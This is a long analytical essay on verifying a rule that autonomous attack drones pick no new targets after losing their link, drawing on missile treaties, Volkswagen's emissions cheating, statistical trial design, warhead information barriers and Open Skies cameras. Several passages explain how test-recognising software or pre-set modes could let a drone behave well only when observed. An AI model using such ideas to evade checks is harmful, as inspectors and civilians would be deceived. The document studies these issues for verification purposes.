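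The detargeting pledge lost some of its symbolic value when politicians presented it as a fact about the missiles. Weldon counted 130 occasions on which Clinton had told audiences that Russian missiles were no longer pointed at America, or, as he often put it, at America's children. Clinton could truthfully have said that Russia had promised this. Because he claimed to know more, opponents of the pledge could easily attack it, and they used the Pentagon's own reports against him. A government that accepted an unverified promise about drones would also be tempted to present it as fact.

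At a ceremony with NATO leaders in Paris in May 1997, Yeltsin announced that Russia would remove the warheads from missiles aimed at NATO countries, but his aides quickly explained that he meant only that Russia would stop targeting them. An inspector could have confirmed the removal by looking under the nose cones, and putting a warhead back takes much longer than retargeting a missile by sending an order over a network. Later that year, Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel (1997) argued in *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* that countries should stop keeping missiles constantly ready to fire. But a country that removes the warheads can no longer use its missiles at short notice, and neither government had intended to give up that ability.

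### A launcher for two kinds of missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. It did not cover missiles on ships or aircraft, as the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* explains. An American destroyer could therefore carry Tomahawk cruise missiles that would have been illegal on land.

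This exemption became awkward when the United States built Aegis Ashore, a land-based version of a missile-defence system designed for ships. Each of the European sites, at Deveselu in Romania and Redzikowo in Poland, has a radar, a command centre and 24 SM-3 interceptors, missiles designed to shoot down other missiles. The launcher derives from the navy's Mk 41, a block of vertical cells that crews load with missiles already packed in canisters. On ships, the same cells take both SM-3s and Tomahawks.

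Russia's main evidence was this resemblance. In a statement carried by the news agency APA, its Foreign Ministry called the deployment a "flagrant violation" of the INF Treaty. President Vladimir Putin said the Americans could load Tomahawks into the tubes without Romania's knowledge. Some Americans took the technical concern seriously. In *Russia May Have Violated the INF Treaty*, Postol (2019) argued that both sites could store and launch Tomahawks.

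The State Department replied in December 2017 with a fact sheet, much of which appears in Defense Mirror's *US Refutes Russian Allegations of US Noncompliance with INF Treaty*. The department said the sites lacked "the software, fire control hardware, support equipment, and other infrastructure" for launching cruise missiles, and that the launcher shared some structural parts with the Mk 41 but was not the same. It added that the United States had never tested the system with offensive missiles and that the sites were defensive under its agreements with Romania and Poland. Brian McKeon, a Pentagon official, had conceded that the system "may look a lot like the system on a cruiser", as quoted in the Atlantic Council's *Top Pentagon Official Disputes Russian Claims that Aegis Ashore Violates INF Treaty*.

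These claims differed in how easily Russia could check them and how much reassurance they offered. A long flight test is hard to hide, so Russia could judge to some extent for itself whether one had taken place. An agreement with Romania restrains the United States only while both governments want it to. Russia could have physically confirmed that fire-control hardware was missing, but only with access to the site. The claim that software was missing offered the weakest assurance, because even if it was true, the software could be installed in an afternoon. The Federation of American Scientists' *Sunday's US Missile Launch, Explained* says that Russia had to rely solely on an American promise.

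The Federation read the INF Treaty as prohibiting a launcher only if it had launched a banned missile from the ground. Negotiators had used this test to avoid arguing about what a launcher could do. Nobody had fired a Tomahawk from a land-based Mk 41 while the treaty was in force, so the Federation thought Russia's legal case failed. This argument did not address Russia's fear about what the sites might do in a war.

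### The test of August 2019

The treaty ended on 2 August 2019, after the United States withdrew over a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729, that it said exceeded the range limit. Sixteen days later, the Pentagon fired a Tomahawk from a land-based Mk 41 launcher, and the missile flew more than 500 kilometres. From the video, it looked as though engineers had simply bolted the launcher to a semi-trailer.

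A Pentagon spokesperson told Jane's, a defence news publisher, that the system tested was not the one operating in Romania and under construction in Poland. But Putin said in Helsinki, three days after the test, that the Americans could launch the same missile from both sites and would need only to change the software.

The test showed that a land-based Mk 41 can fire a Tomahawk if someone connects it to the right equipment. It provided no evidence about the equipment in Romania, so the Pentagon's statement may well have been accurate. But Russian officials had worried all along about conversion, and the Pentagon had now made an existing missile work with an existing launcher on land. American officials had announced the test only in March, so anyone who had been reassured by the missing parts now had reason to ask how soon they might be installed.

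If the treaty had still been in force, the test would also have reopened the legal question. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* describes Russia later making that argument about HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher from which the United States had tested a missile beyond 499 kilometres. Russia said that single test would have brought every HIMARS launcher under the old treaty's ban. Such a rule is easy to apply, because one observed launch counts against the whole type. The Americans could still have replied that the launcher in Romania was a different type.

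### Looking for the missile

In October 2020 Putin suggested that the two sides check each other, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Expands Proposal for Moratorium on INF-Range Missiles* (2020). Russia would get access to the Aegis Ashore sites, and the United States could confirm that Russian bases in Kaliningrad had no 9M729 missiles. The United States had previously refused to let Russia inspect the launchers, according to Izvestia military analyst Anton Lavrov in *The Spanish Leak* (2022).

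The American position changed as Russian troops gathered around Ukraine. On 26 January 2022 the United States gave Russia a confidential reply to its demands for security guarantees, which the Spanish newspaper El País published a week later. *The U.S. and NATO Deliver Written Responses to Russia's Security Demands* (2022), from the Polish research institute PISM, notes that the Pentagon confirmed the document was genuine. In it, the United States offered to discuss a "transparency mechanism" to confirm that there were no Tomahawks at the two sites. Romania and Poland would have to consent, and Russia would have to offer similar access to two ground-launched missile bases chosen by the United States. PISM thought the mechanism would probably involve inspections, and Romania said it was ready for them.

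The offer left out the software. Firing a Tomahawk from Deveselu would take a missile, a compatible launcher, and the software and hardware to control the launch, so the site could not fire one if no Tomahawks were there. A Tomahawk is more than five metres long and each site has room for 24 interceptors, so a small team could check the whole launcher in one visit. The Americans could keep their missile-defence code secret, and the Russians would not have to trust a computer screen that the Americans had set up.

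The same method would have worked in Russia, because an inspector can confirm that a missile is absent without knowing its range. The two governments disagreed about the range of the 9M729, and a Russian display of the missile and its launcher in January 2019 had not persuaded the Americans.

However, finding a launcher empty during one inspection does not prove that it will stay empty. Addressing Putin's complaint about secret loading would have required repeated inspections, or seals or cameras between them. Still, to cheat, a state would have had to bring large missiles across Romania or Poland and load them one by one, which takes longer than changing software and involves more people who might notice or talk.

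Russia replied on 17 February. In its Foreign Ministry's *Press release on submitting a written reaction to the US response* (2022), it accepted that the two sides could consider the American version of the checks "in the future", but insisted that its demands were a package that included an end to NATO's expansion. Russia invaded Ukraine a week later, before the two sides had negotiated how any inspection would work. The Federation of American Scientists had suspected in 2019 that no amount of transparency would satisfy Putin, who seemed to object to missile defences in Europe as such. The February reply does not settle whether that was right, but it shows that both governments could accept a search for missiles in principle after years of arguing about the launchers.

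### What could an inspector look for on a drone?

Searching a missile-defence site for Tomahawks is useful because they are large objects that the forbidden activity requires and missile defence does not. With detargeting, there was no such object to look for, because a missile needs its warhead and guidance computer both to deter an attack, which was allowed, and to start one.

Drones are closer to the detargeting case. A drone that follows the example rule, and so picks no new targets after losing its link, can carry the same explosive charge, camera and recognition computer as one that does pick new targets. Removing the charge would make both harmless. Armies could store charges and drones separately in peacetime, where inspectors could count them, and this would give some warning of preparations for war. But the rule is meant to govern drones during fighting, when the charges would be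 back on.

The recognition computer is the most promising thing to look for. Some armed drones carry only a flight controller, satellite navigation and a camera that sends pictures to the operator. If a state promised to keep a class of drone that way, an inspector could open the casing and check, without access to the source code, that it contained no processor capable of running a recognition model. To break the promise, the state would have to buy, fit and connect a processor in each drone, and some of these might turn up in wreckage.

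Even so, a module is much easier to hide than a Tomahawk. It can be smaller than a paperback, and a technician could plug one in shortly before take-off. Inspectors would also have to judge how much computing power to allow, because a chip that stabilises video or helps a drone navigate without satellites might be able to run a small recognition model too. The limit would need revising as chips and models improved.

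The promise would also require states to give up the tracking that the example rule permits. They might accept that for large aircraft that drop bombs while an operator watches, because the link is usually good and the operator can wait. They are least likely to accept it for small attack drones, which lose their links most often.

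## Missile flight tests and Volkswagen's emissions tests: judging a machine by watching it

An inspector who is not allowed to open a weapon can still watch it work. For most of the Cold War, American and Soviet officials could do little more than that, so they wrote treaties about what satellites, radars and radio receivers could detect from a distance. Regulators test cars in a similar way, by measuring the exhaust while the engine runs. For years, Volkswagen sold cars whose software detected the test and reduced emissions while it lasted. Both histories are relevant to the most obvious way to check a drone's fallback setting, which is to cut its radio link and see what it does.

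### Aircraft that had to look different

The SALT II treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, limited long-range missiles and heavy bombers. But the same airframe can serve as a bomber or in a harmless role. The Soviet Union used 31 of its Myasishchev bombers as tankers to refuel other aircraft, and a satellite photograph of one could not show its crew's orders.

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979; Federation of American Scientists copy) excluded an aircraft of a bomber type from the count only if it had "functionally related observable differences". These were features that indicated whether the aircraft could do a heavy bomber's job and that the other side could see with its own satellites and sensors. The Soviet Union promised to give its 31 tankers such differences within six months of the treaty taking effect. Removing the bomb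 bay would qualify, but painting the tail red would not, because the aircraft could still drop bombs.

For some aircraft, the two sides accepted a weaker requirement. A B-52 without long-range cruise missiles only had to look different from one that carried them, and the difference did not have to affect what the aircraft could do. Such a difference shows which group the owner says an aircraft belongs to, but an owner who wanted to cheat could fit missiles to the aircraft declared not to carry them.

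SALT II also treated flight tests as evidence. If either side flew a cruise missile further than 600 kilometres, every missile of that type counted as long-range. Similarly, once either side had tested or deployed a guided drone to deliver weapons, every drone of that type counted as a weapon carrier. Both sides also promised not to convert unarmed drones into long-range cruise missiles. Neither country ratified the treaty, but both broadly observed it until 1986.

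Photographs can't show a fallback setting, because it has no physical form. The rule about types would carry over better, though it would apply only after observers had seen a drone search for a target after losing its link. The treaty could then presume that every drone of that type would do the same. The owner could not dismiss the incident as one faulty machine, and the presumption would often be correct, since copies of a drone usually run the same software.

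### What missiles broadcast about themselves

A ballistic missile sinks at sea or breaks apart on a range at the end of a test flight, so its engineers have it radio its measurements back as it flies. Anyone with a good receiver in the right place can record this data, called telemetry. SALT II prohibited encrypting telemetry where that would impede verification, leaving the two sides to argue about which measurements were needed for verification.

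START I, signed in 1991, was much stricter. Its main rules on test data, quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, required each side to take measurements during every flight test of a long-range missile, broadcast them unencrypted with limited exceptions, and hand over copies of the tapes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information* explains that, because a tape alone is a string of ones and zeros, the testing side also had to describe how the data were arranged and, for the important measurements, how to convert them into physical values. It had to demonstrate its playback equipment and let the other side buy some.

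The important measurements were how fast each stage accelerated, when the stages separated, and when the missile released its warheads or simulated releasing them. An analyst who knows the engine can use acceleration to work out how heavy a load the missile can carry. If the engine pushes equally hard on two flights but the missile accelerates 10% less on the second, the missile is about 11% heavier. Counting the releases shows how many warheads it can carry, which mattered because the treaty counted warheads by type of missile.

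The testing side could have doctored a tape, but the other side had often recorded the same broadcast and could compare the two. The tapes, in turn, made up for imperfect interception. A declassified American paper released by the NRO, the agency that runs the country's spy satellites, rated the data that Soviet practice allowed the United States to collect as "adequate but not robust" and recommended exchanging tapes to supplement that data.

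The exceptions were narrow. Each side could encrypt data from retired types of missile, and from at most two test flights a year of one existing type. Even then, it could encrypt only data about the front section and its warheads after they had separated, not data about how the stages or the warhead dispenser worked. Both governments could therefore protect their warhead designs while still sharing the data the treaty depended on.

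A drone treaty could copy that division. During a trial, a drone might broadcast a few agreed values, such as whether it had a link, whether it held a target that an operator had entered, and whether weapon release was locked, while everything else stayed encrypted. Another state can check a missile's reported acceleration against the path it tracks on radar, but nothing visible from outside would confirm a drone's report that its weapon release is locked. A dishonest programmer could have the drone transmit "locked" even when it wasn't.

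### New START and the bombers Russia could not check

New START, which took effect in 2011, kept only a small part of the telemetry exchange. Russia had resisted the exchange during the talks, and the United States needed it less because the treaty put no limit on the weight a missile could throw and counted the warheads actually loaded, which inspectors could check at the base. According to the Department of Defense's copy of the telemetry annex, the two sides exchanged recordings only for launches they had agreed on, and those recordings left out data from the warheads. On any other launch, the testing side could use "any method of denying access" to the signal. A Daily Signal article critical of the treaty objected that the two governments had settled on one exchange a year and predicted that Russia would choose tests of its ageing missiles.

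The bigger quarrel was over whether American weapons had lost their nuclear role. To get under the treaty's limits, the United States converted 41 B-52H bombers to carry only conventional weapons and disabled 56 missile tubes, four on each of its 14 ballistic-missile submarines. In February 2018, in a statement carried by TASS, Russia's Foreign Ministry objected that the United States had done the work in a way Russia could not confirm. A year later, according to MPR News (2019), Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov told reporters that the converted weapons might in the worst case carry 1,286 warheads, on top of the 1,550 the treaty allowed. By May 2021, according to The Day's *Russia accuses U.S. of violating nuclear pact ahead of summit*, Russia was also counting four training silos and accusing the United States of exceeding the limit of 800 launchers and bombers by 101. The United States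 said it was complying.

The work on the bombers was modest. According to a 2018 Russian letter quoted in TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*, technicians removed a switch that enables the nuclear codes, along with the box it connects to. They fitted a plate where the switch had been, took out some cable connectors and capped the loose wires. On the submarines, they reportedly removed the gas generators that push the missile out and bolted the covers shut.

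Russia thought a crew could undo all this. American officials did not really dispute that, but replied that the treaty did not require a conversion to be irreversible and that Russian inspectors could keep returning to check for as long as it was in force. The Americans probably had the better case on the text, since the treaty let the converting side choose its procedure and required it to demonstrate the result, but gave the other side no right to reject it.

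Russia had reason to say that the bombers could be converted back to carry nuclear weapons. *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million* (Albon, 2024) reported the US Air Force's estimate for about 30 bombers, or $150,000 each. An official called the work "relatively easy", although fitting it into the maintenance schedule would take until 2029. Nuclear-capable B-52Hs also carry a prominent antenna on each side of the rear fuselage, so anyone can distinguish them from the converted aircraft in a photograph. But Russia's complaint was about wiring inside the aircraft. The antennas are more like SALT II's number plates, which identify an aircraft, than like a missing bomb bay, which limits what it can carry.

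The American answer relied on continuing inspections, which Russia halted in 2022, blaming American sanctions (JURIST, *Russia not resuming New START inspections despite renewed US treaty violation claims*, 2023). The State Department (2025) told Congress that Russia was no longer supplying the data and notifications New START required, which left the United States unable to say how many Russian weapons the treaty covered. The treaty expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. The US Air Force told TWZ that it was ready to make the whole B-52 fleet nuclear-capable again if the president ordered it.

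No replacement is in sight. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) says that President Trump rejected a Russian offer to keep respecting the main limits, and that negotiations had not begun by December. When Trump, Putin and China's President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised only a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. New agreements to allow inspections had become rare long before then. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

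A drone's fallback setting presents a harder version of the B-52 problem, because someone can restore the setting with just a laptop. Restoring a bomber takes parts, a hangar and a place in the maintenance schedule, and even then two governments failed for years to agree on whether those requirements were a sufficient barrier.

### How Volkswagen was caught

American regulators test new cars on rollers that let the wheels turn while the car stays still. A driver follows a published schedule of speeds, and instruments collect the exhaust. The fixed schedule lets regulators compare one car with another, but it also means every manufacturer knows exactly what a test looks like.

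Volkswagen's diesel cars had been passing these tests since the 2009 model year. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, later commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesels on American roads. The council knew that diesels in Europe polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. It expected cars built for the stricter American limits to do better, and nobody was looking for fraud.

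For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) put portable instruments in three cars. The report did not name the cars, but they turned out to be a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. The team drove the cars over five routes in California that included motorway, city streets and a mountain road, and took the Passat on a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between Los Angeles and Seattle.

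The legal limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.043 grams per kilometre. On the five routes, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times that amount and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW stayed at or below the limit except on the hilly route. Yet both Volkswagens passed when California's regulator, the Air Resources Board, tested them on rollers.

A broken part was unlikely to explain these figures, because the same individual cars had passed in the laboratory and failed on the road. The routes were not unreasonable either, since the BMW, also a diesel, came close to the limit in ordinary traffic.

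The measurements revealed a problem but not its cause. Volkswagen spent the following year blaming technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update. The Californian regulators then tested updated cars and found little improvement. They also devised a new test on the rollers, in which they repeatedly drove one part of the official schedule. Emissions rose with the repetitions. The car was still in the laboratory, but it stopped behaving as it did in an official test when the regulators departed from the schedule.

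None of Volkswagen's explanations fitted the results. The company admitted the truth on 3 September 2015, some 16 months after the university's report, and only once Californian and federal regulators had made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesels for sale without a proper explanation. In a notice of violation issued two weeks later, the US Environmental Protection Agency said that the software used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure to detect when a car was being tested. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit.

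The recall had been part of the deception. In a statement of facts agreed with American prosecutors in 2017, Volkswagen admitted that the update had made the software better at recognising tests by having it check whether anyone was turning the steering wheel.

Contag, Li and colleagues (2017) later examined the engine software itself in *How They Did It*. The software tracked how far the car had travelled since the engine started and compared this with stored curves that matched the official test schedules. As long as the car stayed within one of the curves, it ran cleanly. Internal documents described the function as related to engine noise. The researchers then wrote a program to search for similar code and ran it on about 900 versions of engine software, of which more than 400 contained a possible cheat. A Fiat used a cruder rule. Its software reduced exhaust cleaning 26 minutes and 40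 seconds after the engine started, by which time the standard European test was over.

The researchers read the code and explained in detail what years of official testing had missed. But they knew roughly what to look for because someone had already driven the cars on a road.

### Cutting a drone's link in front of observers

In a joint drone trial, foreign observers could pick drones at random from a depot that morning. Technicians then replace the explosive with a dummy of the same weight, connected to a recorder that registers any firing signal. The observers park vehicles around the range, because they would learn nothing from watching a drone that hunts for vehicles fly over an empty field. An operator flies the drone out and either selects a vehicle or does not, while a camera records the operator's screen. The link between the operator and the drone is then cut at a moment the observers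 choose.

The example rule forbids a weapon to select and engage a new target after link loss, so the test results are easy to interpret. If the operator had not chosen a target before the link failed, any firing signal is a breach. If the operator had chosen a truck, the drone may attack only that truck. The most informative test would hide the chosen truck behind smoke just after the link fails and drive a similar one past, to see whether the drone mistakenly switches to it. Observers would have to watch until the drone landed or ran out of power, since a fallback can begin with ten minutes of circling and then move on to a different action.

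Volkswagen's engineers could easily have designed a drone to cheat in this trial as described. Its software could recognise the coordinates of the test range or the electrical signature of a dummy charge. If the observers cut the link by switching off the operator's transmitter, the software could distinguish the silent channel from the noise of real jamming. A timer like the Fiat's could keep the drone harmless for the first twenty minutes of every flight.

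Observers could remove some of these clues. They could cut the link late in some flights and early in others, move the trial to a field they had chosen the day before, and insist on jamming. The owner would not want foreigners to bring their own jammer, because they would learn how much power it takes to defeat the drone, but it could supply the jammer and let the observers press the button. The dummy charge would remain a clue, because no government is likely to let foreign observers stand near a live one during a test of what the drone will attack.

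The larger problem is that an army does not need these tricks. Volkswagen could not tell each car when a test was starting, so it had to write software to detect one, and researchers could eventually find that software in the hundreds of thousands of cars that carried it. An army knows the date of the trial, so it can set its drones to "return" that morning and to "search and attack" when a war begins, without any test-recognising code for others to discover.

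The people who caught Volkswagen also had two advantages that an inspecting state would lack. Anyone can hire a car and drive it under real conditions, but testing an armed drone under real conditions would require a war. Regulators could also keep Volkswagen's new cars off the American market until the company explained itself. An inspecting state that got a suspicious result and a series of technical excuses could do little beyond complaining.

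### What 299 trials would show

Even if the owner is honest, the fallback may not work reliably. As with mines, 299 independent trials without a failure support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the drone breaks the rule in fewer than 1% of link losses.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate ruled out at 95% confidence | Failures still possible in 10,000 link losses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | above 26% | about 2,600 |
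| 30 | above 9.5% | about 950 |
| 59 | above 5% | about 500 |
| 299 | above 1% | about 100 |
| 2,995 | above 0.1% | about 10 |

At ten flights a day, 299 trials take a month. That many trials are affordable for small attack drones that cost a few hundred dollars each, and a drone that flies home can be used again. The observers would need 473 trials in all to support the same claim if there were one failure, and 628 if there were two.

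Even with a perfect score, drones could still make about 100 forbidden attacks in a war in which they lose their links 10,000 times. Whether that is acceptable is a political choice. Negotiators would also have to decide what counts as one trial. Flying the same drone over the same field 299 times in the same weather is closer to repeating one trial than to running 299 independent ones, because software tends to do nearly the same thing when given nearly the same inputs. The calculation doesn't mean much unless the flights differ in light, terrain, types of vehicle and the moment of link loss.

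The test flights also have to vary in the ways that war does. If only 10 of the 299 flights combine a lost link with jammed satellite navigation, the observers have only 10 trials of that combination, and the first row of the table applies. The drone could break the rule in a quarter of such cases without the trials giving the observers much reason to suspect it. In a war, an enemy who jams one signal will often jam the other, so this combination may be the usual case.

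The 299 successes also apply only to the software version used in those flights, and an honest owner will load new versions often, to correct faults and keep up with enemy jamming. Repeating the whole series after every update would be impractical. Watching drones fly also cannot show whether the drones in the depot run the tested program, which is a separate technical problem.

Trials alone would be nearly useless as a check on a government that intends to cheat, but they would still have some value. They would expose honest mistakes, such as a drone attacking the wrong truck in smoke, which the owner would want to fix anyway. They would also require both sides to agree in detail on what counts as link loss and what counts as choosing a target.

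### Why missile tests were harder to avoid

Analysts who monitored missile tests did better because the builders needed the tests. No government would stake its survival on a long-range missile that had never flown. The missile had to fly thousands of kilometres, satellites could see its bright launch, and the engineers needed the telemetry as much as the foreign analysts did. A state could have tried to fit a missile with more warheads than it declared, but it would have wanted to test the dispenser first, and the telemetry recordings would have shown the releases.

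Developers could test a forbidden fallback without a flight of that kind. They already simulate link loss on a computer, as users of the PX4 autopilot do when they test a failsafe. Engineers can train and test target recognition on recorded video. Simulators miss things, so a careful army would want to test its software against real smoke and camouflage before relying on it. But such a flight might cover five kilometres inside a military range, with the measurements saved on a memory card, and from a satellite it would look like any other drone flight.

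The army could even do most of its testing legally. The example rule applies only after link loss, so a drone may find vehicles, choose one and make a dummy attack on its own while its link works and an operator watches. Once that software works, the army only has to change the condition that starts it to produce the forbidden version. An engineer can test that condition on a workbench by unplugging the antenna, then keep the forbidden version on a server until the army wants to use it.

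## Warhead measurements and Open Skies cameras: equipment both sides had to trust

Test flights cannot show which software a drone will carry in a war, so an inspecting state would want to examine the electronics as well. Rival states have twice taken steps towards such inspections. American and Russian scientists designed a machine to measure plutonium from nuclear weapons without revealing how the weapons were made. Members of the Open Skies Treaty examined the cameras on each other's surveillance aircraft before letting the aircraft fly overhead. The cameras went into regular use, but no treaty has yet relied on the plutonium machine or its successors.

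### How an information barrier works

Suppose a state promises to dismantle 100 warheads and presents 100 closed containers. Inspectors need to know that the containers hold warheads rather than scrap. Detectors outside a container can pick up the gamma rays and neutrons that plutonium gives off. But the full readings would reveal the amount and type of plutonium, and a specialist could use them to reconstruct part of the weapon's design.

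An information barrier is equipment that takes these readings, processes them and shows only whether the object passed. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) gives two requirements for it. The host, which owns the warhead, must be sure that the equipment cannot leak a secret, even when it malfunctions. The inspectors must be sure that the result comes from a real measurement and that the host has not hidden a switch that forces a pass. Anything that helps the inspectors check the equipment, such as seeing the raw readings or taking it home afterwards, worries the host. A sealed box reassures the host but gives the inspectors little reason to trust its result.

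In an account reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, Alexander Glaser describes Russian inspectors who visited the United States in the early 2000s and saw a detector's green light instead of the weapon components. One inspector said the test proved only that the Americans had a green LED connected to a battery. Glaser pointed out in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that a state that owns the weapon, builds the detector and controls the room can get a green light whenever it wants.

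The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material around the world, tried to meet both demands in the Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002. They wanted the IAEA to be able to confirm that plutonium taken out of weapons programmes stayed out. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, describe the system that the three parties' experts specified:

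1. The operators calibrate the gamma-ray detector, measure the background radiation and test the neutron counter on a known source.
2. The host puts the closed container in a shielded chamber that blocks signals in both directions.
3. An operator starts the measurement with a simple switch. There is no keyboard through which anyone could enter other commands.
4. Simple computers work out the type and mass of the plutonium. They run a program from a chip that nobody can rewrite, and keep the secret readings in memory that goes blank without power.
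5. A filter compares the results with agreed limits and passes on only a yes or no. Is there plutonium? Is the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1, as in weapons? Is the mass above an agreed minimum?

If anyone opened the equipment during a secret measurement, a separate device would cut the power and so erase the readings.

The design also included a defence against the trick that Volkswagen used. In an "open" mode, inspectors could measure unclassified plutonium and see all the raw data. The measuring computers received no signal indicating which mode was in use, so a dishonest programmer could not simply make them work properly in open mode and give false results in secure mode. The defence was incomplete because the unclassified samples might be quite different from weapons plutonium, and a program could in principle have detected the difference from the radiation.

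### What the joint projects left unsolved

American engineers built two prototypes and demonstrated them in 1999 and 2000. Both developed intermittent faults in secure mode that did not occur in open mode, and the engineers spent a long time looking for the causes because secure mode gave them no diagnostic information. Langner and colleagues suggested showing the host error codes on a private display. That would help with repairs, but the inspectors would need assurance that the host was only reading the codes and not tampering with the machine.

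The parties also argued over who should supply the equipment. According to *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021), if the IAEA had supplied it, the United States or Russia would have examined it by undisclosed methods and might have rejected it without giving a reason, or never returned it. The IAEA would then have had to make sure nobody had tampered with any equipment the host accepted. The three parties agreed to design, build and test everything together, but the project ended before they could do so. Thomas Shea, who had headed the IAEA's office for the initiative, recalled in a conference abstract that new administrations in both countries decided to call it a success and walk away.

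American and Russian laboratories kept working on a prototype, and by 2010 they had demonstrated it to the satisfaction of Russian security officials, which met the host's demand. The IAEA had not yet authenticated it, so the inspectors' demand was still unmet.

Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007, the first between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes a portable, battery-powered barrier built from ordinary commercial components. The barrier checks whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes is above a threshold. The team tested it in 2012 on plutonium samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay in Scotland, improved its accuracy, and tested it again in 2014 on standard samples. They wrote the software twice, once in the high-level language Ada and once in assembly code, which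 is much closer to what the processor executes, to see whether one version would be easier to authenticate.

The detector worked in the laboratory, but the two governments still called it a research tool. They had not settled how far to trust a result when the object in the container was unknown. A 2010 exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment had already shown that a trustworthy detector is not enough if the host controls everything around it. Norwegians played the inspectors, and the British hosts, citing security, would not discuss how the containers were made. The Norwegians therefore could not judge whether the hosts could fool a detector, and they left without a workable inspection plan.

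### A processor from the 1970s

A modern processor has billions of transistors, and inspectors cannot check that none of them forms a hidden switch. Kütt and Glaser therefore built their detector around an Apple IIe home computer and its MOS 6502 processor, a 1970s design with 4,237 transistors. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, mapped its whole circuit and built a working copy from separate transistors. A chip made decades ago is also unlikely to contain a back door for cheating on an inspection that nobody had yet imagined, and it has little spare capacity to hide one.

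The device does not test for plutonium. It compares each object with a template, a stored measurement of an object that both sides accept as genuine. It counts 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes, and sorts them by energy into 12 bins. It then calculates

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

where *Mᵢ* is the count in bin *i* for the object and *Tᵢ* is the count for the template. If the template has 10,000 counts in a bin and the object has 10,300, that bin adds 9 to the total, whereas chance alone adds about 1. An object passes if the total stays below a limit, which the researchers set at 100 for their tests and which treaty parties would have to negotiate.

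Researchers used an old computer with a 6502 processor to measure a cobalt source 150 times, and then another 150 times with a weak caesium source added. The two sets of results were clearly distinct. The whole program takes up about 4,000 bytes, so a specialist could read all of it. But these were small laboratory sources, not warheads, and the computer needed two new circuit cards to power the detector and digitise its signals. Inspectors would have to authenticate those cards too, and confirm that the processor really was a 6502. The researchers planned to use X-ray microscopy for this.

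*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) argues that old processors ease the authentication problem without removing it, because someone must still check the stored software. It uses analogue circuits instead. In tests, these could distinguish highly enriched uranium, which can fuel a bomb, from a fake made of depleted uranium. Each step has made the instrument simpler but limited it to narrower checks. This suits warheads better than drones, whose software is far larger than 4,000 bytes.

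### Certifying a camera

The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory at 72 hours' notice. It took effect in 2002 and eventually had 34 members, including the United States and Russia. *The Open Skies Treaty as a transparency regime* (Spitzer, 2018) explains that the negotiators wanted photographs to show what kinds of vehicle an army had, but not details such as the antenna on a tank. The treaty text (Government of Canada, *Treaty On Open Skies*, 2002) therefore limits cameras to a ground resolution of 30 centimetres. It allows only sensors that all members can buy commercially, and it gives every member the right to take part in certifying them.

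A camera captures less detail from higher up, so certification set a minimum altitude to keep each camera within the 30-centimetre resolution limit. *Open Skies*, a study from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes the method used for film. The aircraft flew at least five times over a target painted with pairs of black bars, which ranged from 50 centimetres wide down to about 6. Ten inspectors from different countries examined the negatives through a magnifier, and each named the narrowest pair they could see as separate bars. The organisers discarded the highest and lowest readings and averaged the other eight. If a camera resolved 25-centimetre bars from 1,000 metres, the minimum altitude was 1,200 metres (1,000 × 30/25), before a correction for contrast.

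At a trial certification in Germany in June 1997, 40 observers from 20 countries also examined the equipment, splitting into groups to visit the aircraft, the painted target and the film laboratory. They could inspect the aircraft by any method that did not damage it, and question its maintenance team and the company that had refitted it. Technicians developed the film overnight in front of them. The procedure still had flaws. In a later exercise, a German target and a French one gave minimum altitudes that differed by 20% because their bars were spaced differently.

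Certification covered only one aircraft of each type, so members needed ways to detect later changes. Before a flight, the observed state could inspect the visiting aircraft and ask it to pass over a calibration target. It could also put its own monitors on board. Covers removable only from outside the aircraft prevented the cameras from being used on the way to and from the observation flight. If a member suspected that a sensor no longer matched the certified version, it could ask for a demonstration.

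### Digital cameras and the dispute of 2018

With film, resolution depended mainly on the lens, the film and the altitude. A digital camera adds software, which could store a sharper picture than the one it displays. The members spent years working out how to deal with this. According to a document hosted by the OSCE, the European security organisation, their experts met seven camera manufacturers in 2008 and began discussing the software that turns sensor readings into pictures. The members agreed on rules for digital cameras in May 2010, and in 2014 Russia became the first to have one certified.

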